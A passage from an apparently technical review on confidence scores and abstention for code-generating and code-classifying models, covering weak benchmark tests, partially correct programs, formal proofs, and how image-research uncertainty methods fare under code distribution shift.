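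p(s | x) = Σ p(y | x), summed over all texts y with behaviour s.

No one can compute this sum exactly, because even a short function has millions of variants. Methods that use it estimate it by sampling several programs and grouping them by what they do when run. The first prediction from image research is ambiguous for code, because "the top output probability" could mean the probability of the most likely text or of the most likely behaviour. The second is closer to a class probability.

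The same splitting makes grading programs by their text unreliable. Jeong, Kim and Park (2026), in *Towards Functional Correctness of Code Models with Selective Generation*, included a baseline that compares each program with the reference solution instead of running it. Programs written by OpenAI's GPT-4o passed the tests 56% to 83% of the time, depending on the dataset. But the baseline answered at most 0.8% of the problems, because it counted nearly every program as wrong for not matching the reference.

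Two programs can also have nearly identical text and do opposite things. *Code-MUE* (Ren, Xue and colleagues, 2026) compares a function that finds the largest number in a list with one that finds the smallest. The functions differ in little more than whether they use > or <, and a neural network that represents code as points in space puts them in the same tight cluster. A confidence score based on how similar a model's attempts look would treat them as agreement.

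### Errors that tests miss

A program can pass all its tests and still be wrong. Let d be the share of wrong programs that the tests catch, and suppose for now that they never reject a correct one. Then

measured risk = d × true risk, so true risk = measured risk / d.

If the tests catch half of all wrong programs, a measured selective risk of 5% means a true risk of 10%.

Early benchmarks had very few tests. HumanEval, a widely used set of 164 small Python problems, averages 9.6 tests per problem. One problem is to return, in sorted order, the elements that two lists share. ChatGPT's function sorted them and then converted the result to a set, which doesn't keep the order, and the original tests didn't expose the mistake. *Is Your Code Generated by ChatGPT Really Correct?* (Liu, Xia and colleagues, 2023) introduced EvalPlus, a tool that raised the average to 764 tests. With these tests,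 26 models were regraded by pass@k, the chance that at least one of k programs passes. The largest drop in pass@k was between 19.3% and 28.9%, depending on k, and two open models overtook ChatGPT. A reduced version with 16 tests per problem was almost as effective, so the choice of inputs matters much more than their number.

Tests can also miss errors in larger programs. SWE-bench gives a coding agent a real code repository and a description of a bug or missing feature, then uses hidden tests to grade the agent's change, called a patch. SWE-bench Verified is a subset of 500 tasks that engineers have screened. According to *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?* (2025), the grading runs only the test files that the original human fix changed, so a patch can pass even if it breaks code that those files don't test.

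In *SWE-ABS*, Yu, Cao and colleagues (2026) wrote stronger tests for about half of the tasks. They first looked for lines near the patch that no test ran. They then had a language model write plausible but wrong patches, and added tests to reject them. The new tests rejected 2,184 (about 20%) of the 11,041 patches that had passed the original tests. In one task, the code has to convert a password to text before passing it on. The original test only tried passwords that were already text, so 25 patches without the conversion passed it.

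The highest-scoring agent fell from 78.8% to 62.2%. If the stronger tests are complete and reject no correct patch, the agent failed 37.8% of the tasks and the original tests caught 21.2 points of that, so d was about 0.56. Both assumptions are doubtful. The stronger tests may reject some correct patches, because Yu and colleagues had a model loosen tests that required details of the original fix, and it may have missed some. They may also be incomplete, as an earlier round of extra tests seems to have been. That round, UTBoost, lowered the same agent's score by only one point, which would have put d at 0.95. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (2025) cites UTBoost for the estimate that agents could pass 5.3% of the Verified tasks without fixing the issue. Any estimate of d depends on the quality of the newer tests, and the next round may well lower it again.

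Which errors the tests miss also matters for abstention. In the earlier example of ten programs with errors at ranks 6, 9 and 10, AUROC was 0.90. If the tests miss the error at rank 10, the measured AUROC drops to 0.75, because a wrong program with very low confidence now counts as correct. If they miss the error at rank 6, the measured AUROC rises to a perfect 1.0. The developer could then accept the top eight programs and see no errors, although the program at rank 6 is wrong.

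The second case is more worrying, and there is reason to expect it because subtle errors can escape both the tests and the model. A program that crashes on its first line is easy for the tests to catch and probably easy for the model to doubt. Suppose 20 of 100 programs are wrong. Ten have obvious errors, all of which the tests catch, and ten have subtle errors, of which the tests catch two, so d is 0.6. If a threshold accepts 50 programs, including five with subtle errors and none with obvious ones, and the tests catch one of those five, the measured risk is 2%. Dividing by d raises the estimate to 3.3%, but the true risk is 10%.

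The evidence for this is indirect. Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026) notes that logic bugs, in which software breaks the implicit rules for how it should work, rarely trigger the failures that automated tools detect. The 25 patches with the same missing conversion also suggest that models can agree on a mistake that tests miss, and agreement usually raises confidence. But Yu and colleagues could strengthen the tests for about as many tasks in SWE-bench Pro, a harder benchmark, as in SWE-bench Verified, so weak tests aren't limited to easy problems, where confidence is presumably highest. Leaderboard patches don't come with confidence scores, so these audits can't show how d changes with confidence. Until someone measures that, a developer should estimate d on accepted programs only and treat a correction based on all programs as optimistic.

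### No general way to check equivalence

No method can decide for every program whether it always behaves like a reference solution, so such a comparison cannot always replace tests. For any program P, we can write a program Q that runs P, ignores the result and then returns 0. Q is equivalent to the one-line program "return 0" exactly when P eventually stops. A method that always decided equivalence would also decide whether any program stops, which Alan Turing proved impossible in 1936.

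As a practical substitute, Wei and colleagues run both programs on a list of inputs and treat them as equivalent if all the outputs match. A single mismatch proves that the programs differ, but matching outputs don't prove that they are equivalent unless every possible input has been tested. Exhaustive testing is possible in principle when the inputs are limited, but a function of two 32-bit integers has 2⁶⁴ possible inputs, which would take about 585 years to test at a billion per second.

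No general procedure can therefore produce the true labels needed to compute d, so every estimate above compares one set of tests with a better one. People and tools can still prove many individual programs correct.

### Programs that are almost correct

A label is either right or wrong, but a program can work on most inputs. Jeong and colleagues build this into their definition of correctness, which they call α-code entailment. Let a test generator produce random pairs of an input u and its expected output v. A program counts as correct if

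P(the program's output on u is v) ≥ 1 − α.

Under this definition, a program is correct if it passes at least a share 1 − α of the tests that the generator could produce, so at α = 0 it has to pass all of them. Jeong and colleagues get their tests by fuzzing, which means running a reference solution on many automatically varied inputs. Their default is α = 0.35, so a program that fails a third of the tests still counts as correct.

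The selective risk for the same set of programs can depend on α. Suppose a model accepts five programs that pass 100%, 100%, 98%, 90% and 60% of the possible tests. The selective risk is 60% at α = 0, 40% at α = 0.05 and 20% at α = 0.35. If the selective risk is guaranteed to be at most 30% at α = 0.35, up to 30% of the accepted programs can still fail more than 35% of their tests, and each of the others can fail up to 35%.

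A tolerance above zero is useful because a finite number of tests can show that a program meets it. By the standard binomial bound, a program that passes seven random tests in a row has a true pass rate of at least 65%, with 95% confidence. Establishing a pass rate of at least 95% takes 59 passes in a row, and 99% takes 299, but no number of passes can establish 100%.

The definition also depends on how the generator picks inputs. A date function that fails only on 29 February gives the right answer on more than 99.9% of randomly chosen dates. It would count as correct at α = 0.001, but every 29 February it would fail for everyone who used it on the current date.

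### One program or the whole task

An image classifier normally gives the same answer each time it sees the same image. A language model can write a different program on every attempt, so a developer can ask two questions: is this program correct, and can the model do this task at all? Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Task Abstention for Large Language Models in Code Generation*, measure the second with H@k, the chance that k sampled programs are all wrong. If n sampled programs include c correct ones, the estimate is

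H@k = C(n − c, k) / C(n, k),

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. This is one minus the usual estimate of pass@k. With three correct programs out of ten, H@1 is 7/10. H@3 is 35/120, or about 0.29, and H@5 is 21/252, or about 0.08. Under the rule of Zhou and colleagues, the model should refuse a task if H@k is above a chosen tolerance. With a tolerance of 0.5, it should refuse this task if it gets one attempt and accept it if it gets three.

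Accepting the task makes sense only if someone can pick out a correct program afterwards. A developer with good tests can run all five attempts and keep one that passes. But without tests, a developer who uses the first program has a 70% chance of an error, however low H@5 is.

Refusing tasks can help one model and not another, even when both have the same error rate. Suppose one model has a 50% chance of success on every task, while another always succeeds on half of the tasks and always fails on the rest. With five attempts, the first model's average H@5 is 1/32 and the second's is 1/2. A perfect rule for refusing tasks would remove all of the second model's errors but leave the first model's error rate at 50%. Similarly, pooled AUROC reflects differences between tasks as well as differences between attempts at the same task, while AUROC within problems reflects only differences between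 attempts.

### Prompts with more than one right answer

Sometimes the prompt doesn't fully specify what the program should do. Zhou and colleagues give the example of a function that returns the nth Fibonacci number, where the task doesn't say what to do if n is negative. One program might raise an error, another might return 0 and a third might call itself until it crashes, yet all three are correct for every valid n. If the test inputs include a negative number, a confidence score based on agreement among samples will be too low. Zhou and colleagues therefore discard test inputs on which many programs fail or disagree. Liu and colleagues instead state the allowed inputs in each problem. Wei and colleagues avoid the issue by studying only tasks with a single correct behaviour, so their results may not apply to more open-ended requests.

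Ambiguity also makes tests reject correct programs. In one SWE-bench Verified task, the goal is to stop a date-selection widget from crashing on very large numbers, but the hidden test passes only if the widget returns exactly the text "0-0-0", which appears nowhere in the issue. Aggarwal and Hu (2026, *Spec-Test Coverage Gap*) used two language models to look for such unstated requirements and flagged a task only if both models agreed. On tasks that people had already examined, this method caught 89% of those with overly strict tests and wrongly flagged 4% of the sound ones. Across the full benchmarks, it flagged 23% of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified and 35% of those in SWE-bench Pro.

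They then had a model loosen the flagged tests and regraded 2,186 failed patches, of which 61% now passed. Some of these may still be wrong, because looser tests can let wrong patches through. When they forced the model to loosen tests that neither judge had flagged, 29% of the failed patches passed. But the gap between 61% and 29% suggests that many of the original rejections were mistakes.

OpenAI's audits also found many faulty benchmark tasks. For *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), engineers reviewed 138 Verified tasks that the company's o3 model did not solve consistently, and found serious problems in the tests or descriptions of 59.4%. The share among all 500 tasks is surely lower, since these were ones the model struggled with. One test imports a function called get_annotation, a name that appears nowhere in the task, so a fix that uses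 any other name fails. *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, also from OpenAI, estimates that about 30% of SWE-bench Pro tasks are broken, some because the tests are too strict and others because they are too weak.

If s is the share of correct programs that the tests reject, the earlier formula becomes

measured risk = d × true risk + s × (1 − true risk).

With a true risk of 10%, d = 0.5 and s = 0.05, the measured risk is 9.5%. This is close to the true risk only because the two errors nearly cancel. They don't cancel in the ranking, because a correct program that the tests reject counts as a confident mistake and a wrong program that passes counts as a success.

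Strict tests can also exaggerate the effect of a distribution shift. OpenAI found evidence that models do better on tasks they saw in training because the training data included details that the tests require and the prompt omits. For example, one task requires a parameter called edit_only, and GPT-5.2's reasoning included the detail that Django, a web framework, had added it around version 4.1. A model's training data can't include such details for a library released after the data ends. Its measured accuracy would fall on the new library even if its programs were just as good as before, and any worsening in measured selective risk or AUROC may partly have the same cause.

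Ambiguity limits confidence in both image classification and code generation. A photograph of a dog on a sofa may carry a label for only one of them, an ambiguity that Rabanser and Papernot's error bound already allows for. Similarly, if a prompt has two equally plausible readings and the tests accept only one, no model can be right more than half of the time except by luck or memory. The two fields are less alike in the errors they miss. When an annotator mislabels an image, the label is wrong whichever network one tests, and a second look usually fixes it. But whether a test suite misses an error depends on the program the model wrote, and a better model may write errors that are harder to catch.

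### Running and proving code

Code also has a large advantage over images because a developer can check it without relying on the model's confidence. A compiler can reject a program even when the model's confidence is high, and a test run can reveal a crash. The only comparable check on whether a picture shows a dog or a wolf is to ask someone else to look at it.

The strongest evidence of this kind is a formal proof, a mathematical argument that a program has some property for every allowed input, written so that a computer can check each step. A tool could answer only when the proof passes this check and abstain otherwise, so it would not need a confidence threshold that could go out of date. Until recently, such proofs took experts years. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) reports that the company and its partner Theorem had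 the Claude model prove security properties of the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries. In the process, Claude found bugs that had gone unnoticed for years.

The proofs cover much less than full correctness and would not rule out a function that reliably returns the wrong number. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) explains that they concern 239 entry points, the places where automated tests feed inputs into the libraries. The proofs show that the compiled programs would exit normally, without a crash, a memory error or a failed assertion, for inputs under 64 MB and within a mathematical model of a RISC-V processor and Linux.

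Proving that a program does what someone wanted requires a specification, and this is where "verified" can be misleading. Vempaty, Sompalle and colleagues (2026), in *Verified but Vacuous*, rebuilt a published system in which a language model writes programs in Dafny, a language with a built-in proof checker. On HumanEval, the checker accepted 99.1% of the programs. But 94.7% of the accepted programs had no postcondition, the statement of what the result must satisfy, so the checker had confirmed such things as that the program stops and nothing general about its answers. Only 1.9% had a postcondition that referred to a separately defined specification. (A postcondition without such a reference can still be meaningful, as Vempaty and colleagues point out.)

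They also tested their own system, which requires the reference. Of its verified programs, 11.5% failed hidden tests on one benchmark and 14.8% on another, where only 7.8% of attempts succeeded end to end. As a rule for abstention, the system has low coverage and a selective risk well above zero. A specification can be too weak even if the proof is flawless. For instance, if the task is to find the largest number in a list and the specification only requires the result to be zero or more, a program that returns 0 for the list 5, 3, 7 passes.

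Tolmach and Klaus (2026) argue in *The proof is in the spec* that proofs have become easier to produce, which has moved the bottleneck to writing specifications and choosing assumptions. They wrote it for a company that sells verification services, so they have a commercial interest in that conclusion, but the results of Vempaty and colleagues support it. If a model writes the specification as well as the program, the developer still needs to know how likely the model is to have understood the request. Distribution shift can also enter through the assumptions. A proof about a function that calls a library depends on a description of what the library does. If that description is of last year's version, the proof will still check, but the function may fail.

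## Image methods applied to code classifiers and token completion

Many code models only label existing code, for example as "vulnerable" or "safe", or fill in a single missing token (one name or symbol). They choose each answer from a fixed list, and a computer can compare it with a recorded answer, so researchers can use the confidence scores from image classification almost unchanged. The six predictions are therefore most likely to hold for these models. A score that fails on single tokens probably won't work on whole functions, but a score that works on tokens may still fail on functions.

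### Missing tokens and method names

*Estimating Predictive Uncertainty Under Program Data Distribution Shift* (2021), an early test, trained small networks on two tasks using seven open-source Java projects. In code completion, a network predicts a missing token from the code around it. In method naming, it predicts a function's name from its body. To create shifts, the researchers trained on old releases and tested on newer ones, trained on one project and tested on another, or trained on one programmer's files and tested on other people's.

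Newer code lowered accuracy only slightly. When networks trained on releases from November 2013 were tested on releases from February 2021, accuracy fell from 45.5% to 44.3% on completion and from 30.0% to 29.1% on naming. The researchers attribute the small drop to most files in a project staying the same. Changing the project lowered accuracy much more. A naming network trained on Presto, a database query engine, got 47% of the names right on other Presto files but only 20% on Elasticsearch, a search engine. Within Elasticsearch, changing the programmer lowered the naming network's accuracy by between 0.4 and 22 percentage points, depending on whose files it was tested on.

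The study compared five confidence scores. Three come from image research: plain softmax, temperature scaling and dropout sampling. The other two, Dissector and mutation testing, come from research on how to test software that contains neural networks.

Dissector rests on the idea that a network should grow more sure of a right answer as the input passes through its layers. One trains a small extra classifier on the output of several intermediate layers, then measures how strongly each of these classifiers supports the answer that the whole network finally gives:

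support = p(final answer) / (p(final answer) + p(strongest other answer))

The confidence score is a weighted average of the support at each layer, with more weight on later layers. Suppose a network fills a gap with the name "size". At layer 1, the extra classifier gives "size" a probability of 0.10 and the most likely other name 0.30, so the support is 0.10 / (0.10 + 0.30), or 0.25. At layer 5 the probabilities are 0.30 and 0.30, so the support is 0.50, and at layer 9 they are 0.60 and 0.20, so it is 0.75. Weighting each layer by its number gives a score of (1 × 0.25 + 5 × 0.50 + 9 × 0.75) / 15, or 0.63. A network that switched to "size" only at the end would get a lower score, even if its final softmax probability were the same.

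Mutation testing makes many slightly damaged copies of a network, for example by adding random noise to its weights or shuffling some of them. It then counts how often the damage changes the answer:

label change rate = (copies that give a different answer) / (all copies)

If 30 of 100 copies change their answer, the rate is 0.30, and a high rate means low confidence. The method was designed to catch adversarial inputs, which are inputs altered to fool the network. These tend to lie close to the boundary between two answers, so slight damage to the network changes its answer. With 100 copies, the rate can take only 101 values, and it can't rank the inputs on which no copy changes its answer.

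The table shows how well the five scores detected errors on familiar code, giving each score's lowest and highest AUROC across five datasets. For Dissector and mutation testing, the researchers tried several variants and reported the best, which slightly inflates the results for these two methods.

| Confidence score | Code completion | Method naming |
|---|---|---|
| Softmax | 0.84–0.86 | 0.56–0.87 |
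| Temperature scaling | 0.83–0.86 | 0.50–0.87 |
| Dropout sampling | 0.50 | 0.75–0.90 |
| Dissector | 0.61–0.64 | 0.73–0.94 |
| Mutation testing | 0.61–0.67 | 0.67–0.84 |

On token completion, the top softmax probability detected errors as well as it does on ImageNet, and no other score beat it. On naming, it was the best of the five scores on only one dataset and little better than chance on another. The researchers attribute the poor results to the networks' low accuracy, but their figures don't fit that explanation well. The top softmax probability had an AUROC of 0.82 with a network that got 28% of the names right, and only 0.61 with one that got 47% right.

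Dropout sampling failed completely on token completion, probably because of the network and not the task. The completion network had a single layer after its input layer and was trained without dropout, and nearly all of its dropout scores were close to 1. Dissector also needs a deeper network, since it computes its score by comparing layers. Because each task had its own kind of network, the table is weaker evidence about completion and naming as tasks than it seems.

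On two of the naming datasets, temperature scaling lowered AUROC from 0.79 to 0.52 and from 0.61 to 0.50. When there are many possible names, a high temperature spreads probability so thinly that every top probability is near zero, and the small differences that remain depend mostly on the number of candidate names. This doesn't contradict the prediction about recalibration, which covers only methods that keep the order of scores. But a developer who applies temperature scaling to a model with many possible outputs can lose a useful ranking.

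All five scores got worse at detecting errors as the shifts grew stronger and accuracy fell. Softmax held up best on completion, while dropout sampling and Dissector held up best on naming.

### A larger model and stronger shifts

Networks this small are a poor guide to modern code models, so Li, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Uncertainty Awareness of Large Language Models Under Code Distribution Shifts*, ran a similar experiment on CodeLlama-7B, a language model with 7 billion parameters. They used the same seven Java projects and the same two tasks. The model performed very poorly at both without further training, so they fine-tuned it. Although CodeLlama can write whole programs, they tested it only on predicting a masked token from the code before it and a name for a function.

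They graded the answers by F1, a measure that gives partial credit. Precision P is the share of the predicted words that are right, recall R is the share of the right words that the model predicted, and

F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

If the right name is countLines, the answer "count" has a precision of 1 and a recall of 1/2 (F1 0.67), and "countBlankLines" has a precision of 2/3 and a recall of 1 (F1 0.80). Synonyms count as matches. For error detection, however, an answer was either right or wrong.

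Each kind of shift came in three strengths. For time shift, the releases ran from June 2020 to January 2022, about half a year apart. For project shift, the model was trained on four projects and tested on Hadoop, Gradle and Elasticsearch, in order of how much their token frequencies differed from the training code. For author shift, the files came from four groups of programmers. Project shift changed the token frequencies far more than time or author shift did.

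Li and colleagues also trained an ensemble of five models. The table compares the ensemble with a single model on familiar code and on code with the strongest version of each shift.

| Task and shift | Single model, familiar | Single model, shifted | Ensemble's lead, familiar | Ensemble's lead, shifted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Completion, time | 71.9 | 67.5 | 0.7 | 3.2 |
| Completion, project | 68.1 | 64.8 | 2.1 | 0.9 |
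| Completion, author | 73.7 | 71.4 | 1.4 | 1.1 |
| Naming, time | 48.0 | 46.9 | 1.5 | 1.7 |
| Naming, project | 53.6 | 46.8 | 0.8 | 2.0 |
| Naming, author | 50.9 | 44.5 | 0.2 | 1.7 |

The ensemble did better in every row, and in four of the six its lead grew as the shift increased. In a separate test with a more drastic shift, from a tool that evaluates clone detectors to a business web platform, its lead was 3.3 points on completion and 5.2 on naming. These results reasonably support the prediction that ensembles help most under shift, at least for answer quality. The gains are modest, perhaps because the five models all started from the same pre-trained CodeLlama and differed only in their fine-tuning. The members of an image-classifier ensemble usually start from different random weights, so their predictions can differ more.

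Li and colleagues' graphs of error detection show the same pattern as the image research. AUROC fell for every method as the shifts got stronger. Dissector had the highest AUROC under shift and the ensemble was relatively stable, while mutation testing sometimes did worse than the plain softmax.

The ranking was still useful. Li and colleagues plotted F1 against the share of inputs on which the model abstained, and found that abstaining raised F1 even under the strongest shifts. Dissector and the ensemble needed the fewest abstentions to reach a given F1, while mutation testing improved on the softmax only slightly. F1 came close to 100% on completion once the model abstained on enough inputs, but it never did on naming, where even the names the model was most sure of included a fair number of mistakes.

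Dissector detected errors best but was among the worst-calibrated methods. Mutation testing gave confidence that matched accuracy better than the softmax's, but it ranked errors poorly. A developer who chose between the two by calibration error would have picked the worse one for abstention. The ensemble was only slightly better calibrated than the single model, a smaller improvement than Ovadia, Nado and colleagues had found on damaged images.

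The methods also differ greatly in how much computation they need. The preparation column covers producing a method's adjusted predictions, including steps such as training extra models, and the scoring column covers calculating the uncertainty scores.

| Method | Preparation (seconds) | Scoring (seconds) | Total relative to softmax |
|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax | 0 | 65 | 1 |
| Temperature scaling | 69 | 75 | 2 |
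| Dissector | 135 | 71 | 3 |
| Ensemble of 5 models | 3,162 | 87 | 50 |
| Dropout sampling, 10 passes | 5,973 | 158 | 94 |
| Mutation testing, 100 copies | 7,917 | 132 | 124 |

Nearly all of the ensemble's factor of 50 is time spent training the models on one pass through the data, which a developer does once and not for every prediction. Even so, Dissector looks like the better choice, since it detected errors at least as well and took three times as long as the softmax. It needs access to the model's internal layers, so it can't be used on models that a company offers only over the internet.

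### Vulnerable and defective code

In token completion, the surrounding code usually provides a lot of information about the missing token. Finding a security flaw is harder, because a vulnerable function can look almost exactly like a safe one. In *Beyond Confidence*, Rathnasuriya and Yang (2026) tested abstention on two classification tasks of this kind. One is to label C functions from the video tool FFmpeg and the machine emulator QEMU as vulnerable or clean. The other is to sort contest programs into four groups: correct, wrong output, too slow and crashing. They compared 13 confidence scores on seven models, from CodeBERT, a small model pre-trained on code and text, to CodeLlama-7B. The training and test code came from the same collections, so the results apply to familiar code and are not direct evidence about shift.

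The models classified contest programs with 76% to 85% accuracy. On vulnerabilities, their accuracy was only 60% to 64%, compared with about 54% for always choosing the more common label. The larger models were no better than the smaller ones.

Rathnasuriya and Yang measured abstention by the area under the accuracy-rejection curve (AUARC), the accuracy of accepted answers averaged over all levels of coverage. It is essentially one minus AURC, so higher is better. Many scores were 0.68 to 0.75 on vulnerabilities and 0.89 to 0.93 on contest programs.

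Whether that is good depends on the accuracy of the model. A random ranking has an AUARC equal to the accuracy a. Averaging the accuracy of a perfect ranking over all levels of coverage gives

best possible AUARC = a + a · ln(1/a)

CodeBERT has an accuracy of 0.633 on vulnerabilities, so a random ranking would give an AUARC of 0.633 and a perfect one 0.923. Its actual AUARC was 0.754, which is about 0.58 on the scale that Cattelan and Silva used for image classifiers, where 0 is perfect and 1 is random. The accurate ImageNet classifier in their study scored 0.440 before they repaired its confidence. So for vulnerabilities, the top probability is a weaker error detector than we would expect from the image research. For contest programs, the best AUARC corresponds to between 0.20 and 0.46 on the same scale, depending on which model achieved it, and that is within the usual range for images.

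Wrong or debatable labels may cause part of the trouble with vulnerabilities, and no confidence score can correct for them. Rathnasuriya and Yang also suggest that the models rely on surface patterns. A model that has learned what safe code usually looks like will be confident about a well-written function with a subtle flaw, the kind reviewers most need help finding.

Several different scores gave CodeBERT almost the same AUARC, about 0.754, because the task has only two classes. The runner-up's probability is always one minus the top probability p, so the margin is 2p − 1 and the ratio is p / (1 − p). Both increase with p, while entropy decreases, so all the scores rank the functions in the same order of confidence. Their calibration errors still ranged from 12% to more than 35%.

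Rathnasuriya and Yang ran the cleanest available test of recalibration on code, fitting Platt scaling, isotonic regression and a simplified temperature scaling on held-out data. Their temperature scaling divides the finished score by a constant, so unlike the usual kind it keeps predictions in the same order. Platt scaling and isotonic regression generally cut the calibration error substantially. For CodeBERT's entropy score on vulnerability detection, isotonic regression lowered it from 12.9% to 2.2%, while the AUARC stayed at about 0.754. Across models, scores and tasks, selective prediction improved marginally at best. A method that strictly keeps the order cannot improve selective prediction, so the experiment mainly confirms that ties and rounding don't matter much in practice.

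An extreme case was mutual information, an entropy-based measure of how unsure a model is. On contest programs, isotonic regression reduced its calibration error for CodeBERT from 72.1% to 0.1%, though the starting figure means little because mutual information isn't a probability. But across the models, mutual information's AUARC after recalibration was only 0.77 to 0.84, about what a random ranking would give models with 76% to 85% accuracy. Isotonic regression can achieve near-perfect calibration by giving almost every input the same score, the model's overall accuracy.

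Isotonic regression can give many programs the same score, which Rathnasuriya and Yang call bucket collapse. This matters even when the original scores ranked the programs reasonably well. If 400 programs all score 0.82 and the developer wants to accept 200 of them, the choice depends on something arbitrary, such as the order of the files. Rathnasuriya and Yang recommend checking how many inputs share a score before setting a threshold.

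Results at the high-confidence end are also unreliable because they rest on few functions. As the models rejected more functions, accuracy stopped rising smoothly and began to fluctuate. The vulnerability test set has 2,732 functions, so a model that answers only its most confident 1% keeps 27, and a single error among those lowers accuracy by 3.7 percentage points. Confirming a 1% error rate on accepted answers would require a much larger test set.

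They also point out that some errors are more serious than others. In a security review, accepting "clean" for a vulnerable function is much worse than accepting "vulnerable" for a clean one. A single selective risk combines both errors, so they suggest measuring how often the first one occurs among accepted answers.

In *On Calibration of Pre-trained Code models*, Zhou, Sha and Peng tested the calibration of five pre-trained models on four code classification tasks, using both familiar data and data unlike the training set. They found that such models can be overconfident, and that temperature scaling and label smoothing can help. They did not measure how well confidence scores rank wrong predictions against correct ones.

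### Detecting unfamiliar code

In image research, methods built to detect unfamiliar inputs sometimes outperformed the softmax when the inputs belonged to new classes. On code, they did worse than the softmax even in that case. The classifiers in CodeS, a benchmark by Hu and colleagues, predict which contest problem a program solves. In the clearest test, they tested a small convolutional network on solutions to problems that were not in its training data, so every answer had to be wrong.

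| Detector | Python, 75 problems | Java, 250 problems | Python, 800 problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax | 0.91 | 0.81 | 0.79 |
| Mahalanobis distance | 0.71 | 0.71 | 0.53 |
| Outlier exposure | 0.61 | 0.53 | 0.50 |
| ODIN | 0.61 | 0.45 | 0.13 |

Outlier exposure retrains the network with a special objective, and ODIN adjusts the softmax with a temperature and small changes to the input. ODIN's AUROC of 0.13 means that it rated a new problem as more familiar than an old one in about 87% of comparisons. On the smaller Python collection, ODIN separated new programmers' code from the old programmers' code with an AUROC of 0.83, even though the change of programmers barely affected accuracy. Hu and colleagues concluded that detectors from other fields don't carry over to code, but they tried only one network and four detectors.

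A detector can also be good at spotting unfamiliar code but bad at spotting errors. When Li and colleagues moved CodeLlama from the clone-detection tool to the web platform, mutation testing was the best method they tried for spotting unfamiliar code. Its AUROC on completion reached up to 0.78, compared with 0.70 for the softmax and at most 0.67 for the ensemble. At detecting errors, the ensemble was near the top and mutation testing near the bottom. Jaeger, Lüth and colleagues found the same pattern on images, and the result on code strongly supports the prediction that good OOD detectors need not be good error detectors. Dissector is a partial exception, since it did well at both tasks.

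### Falling accuracy that detectors miss

Accuracy can fall sharply on unfamiliar code even when no detector reliably tells that code from familiar code. In an early example, the naming network's accuracy dropped from 47% to 20% when it moved from Presto to Elasticsearch. In *Estimating Predictive Uncertainty Under Program Data Distribution Shift*, the softmax separated the two projects with an AUROC of 0.49, slightly worse than chance, and the best of the five scores reached only 0.59. The syntax changes that Shi and colleagues tested also lowered accuracy, by up to 15.7 points, but every detector's average AUROC stayed below 0.59.

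This sounds like a complete failure of the confidence scores, but a little arithmetic suggests otherwise. Suppose confidence depends only on whether an answer is right. Right answers then get the same spread of scores before and after the shift, and so do wrong answers. Let accuracy be a before the shift and b after it, and let A be the AUROC for detecting errors. Now pick one familiar and one shifted input:

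- With probability a(1 − b), the familiar answer is right and the shifted one is wrong, and the familiar one gets the higher confidence with probability A.
- With probability (1 − a)b, it is the reverse, and the familiar one gets the higher confidence with probability 1 − A.
- In all other cases both are right or both are wrong, and the comparison is a coin flip.

Adding these up gives

AUROC for detecting the shift = ½ + (a − b)(A − ½)

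If accuracy drops by 15.7 points under a shift, even a perfect error detector would recognise the shift with an AUROC of only 0.58. The low shift-detection figures that Shi and colleagues report are therefore compatible with either excellent or terrible error detection, which they didn't measure. Confidence scores that detect a shift poorly may still be useful for deciding when a model should abstain.

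The formula also helps explain why the small network in CodeS seemed so much better at detecting shifts. On the smaller Python collection, a change in token frequencies lowered its accuracy by 36 points, and its softmax detected the change with an AUROC of 0.83. The drop in accuracy alone could produce an AUROC of at most 0.68, so the network's confidence must also have fallen on the answers it still got right. Pre-trained models lost only 1.6 to 3.3 points on the same data, so a detector had much less to find.

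However, a confidence threshold becomes less reliable when a shift lowers accuracy without changing the scores. None of these studies fixed a threshold on familiar code and then measured the error rate after the shift, but combining two of them gives an estimate. In experiments by Hu and colleagues, the language model RoBERTa classified 99.5% of familiar Python programs correctly and 86.7% of those with unusual syntax. Shi and colleagues found that a softmax threshold that accepts 95% of familiar inputs rejects on average only 7.4% of inputs with changed syntax. If that average held here, errors would make up 6.4% of the accepted answers even in the best case, where every rejected program was one of RoBERTa's mistakes. On familiar code they would make up at most 0.6%, so the error rate would rise more than tenfold. The estimate is rough because the 7.4% is an average over several tasks.

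Shi and colleagues found one shift that was easy to detect. In their code search task, a model has to find the function that matches a description among many candidates. They measured success by the mean reciprocal rank, which is 1 if the right function always comes first and 0.5 if it always comes second. When the names and symbols in the Python functions changed, RoBERTa's mean reciprocal rank fell from 0.60 to 0.18. Across the search datasets, the score of the best match detected this kind of change with an AUROC of 0.87. The models had relied on words that the description and the code shared, so changing the names both caused wrong answers and lowered the match score. Changes in syntax structure hardly affected search, and the match score detected them no better than chance, with an AUROC of 0.50.

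They also tested three code-generation tasks with two older, fairly small models, CodeT5 and PLBART. The first was program repair, in which the model rewrites a faulty Java function. When the syntax structure changed, the share of repairs that matched the reference fell by 7 to 11 percentage points. The best detector reached an AUROC of 0.64, but it used the probability the model gave to the reference repair, which isn't available when the model is in use. The best detector that didn't need the reference used a distance between internal features and reached 0.63.

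The second was translation between Java and C#. A change of language took exact matches from between 64% and 68% to zero. The probability of the reference translation detected this almost perfectly, with an AUROC of 0.99, but again only because the detector had the answer. The model's average uncertainty about each token, which doesn't depend on having a reference, reached 0.85. Every translation counted as wrong, so detecting the shift also caught the errors, as with new classes of images. (Both tasks grade by matching text, which can count correct answers as wrong.)

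The third, writing Python that calls functions whose interfaces have changed since training, was closest to everyday use. Answers were graded by running the code. CodeT5 solved 5.9 percentage points fewer of the shifted problems than of the familiar ones, and PLBART solved 2.4 points more. With only 134 problems in each test set, these differences amount to about eight and three programs. The best detector, which used the distance between internal features, recognised the changed interfaces with an average AUROC of 0.68 across the two models. A tool that abstained whenever this distance was large would have held back answers from both models, though only CodeT5 had become less accurate.

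## Confidence scores for whole programs

The top output probability was a strong error detector on single tokens, as image research predicts, but that prediction is much less accurate when a model writes a whole program. Many texts can express the same behaviour, so a program has no single top probability. Developers have to combine the probabilities of individual tokens into a score or ask the model for one. Most of these scores rank correct programs above incorrect ones better than chance, but usually less reliably than scores do in image classification, and which score works best depends on the model and the task.

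### Four scores that need only one program

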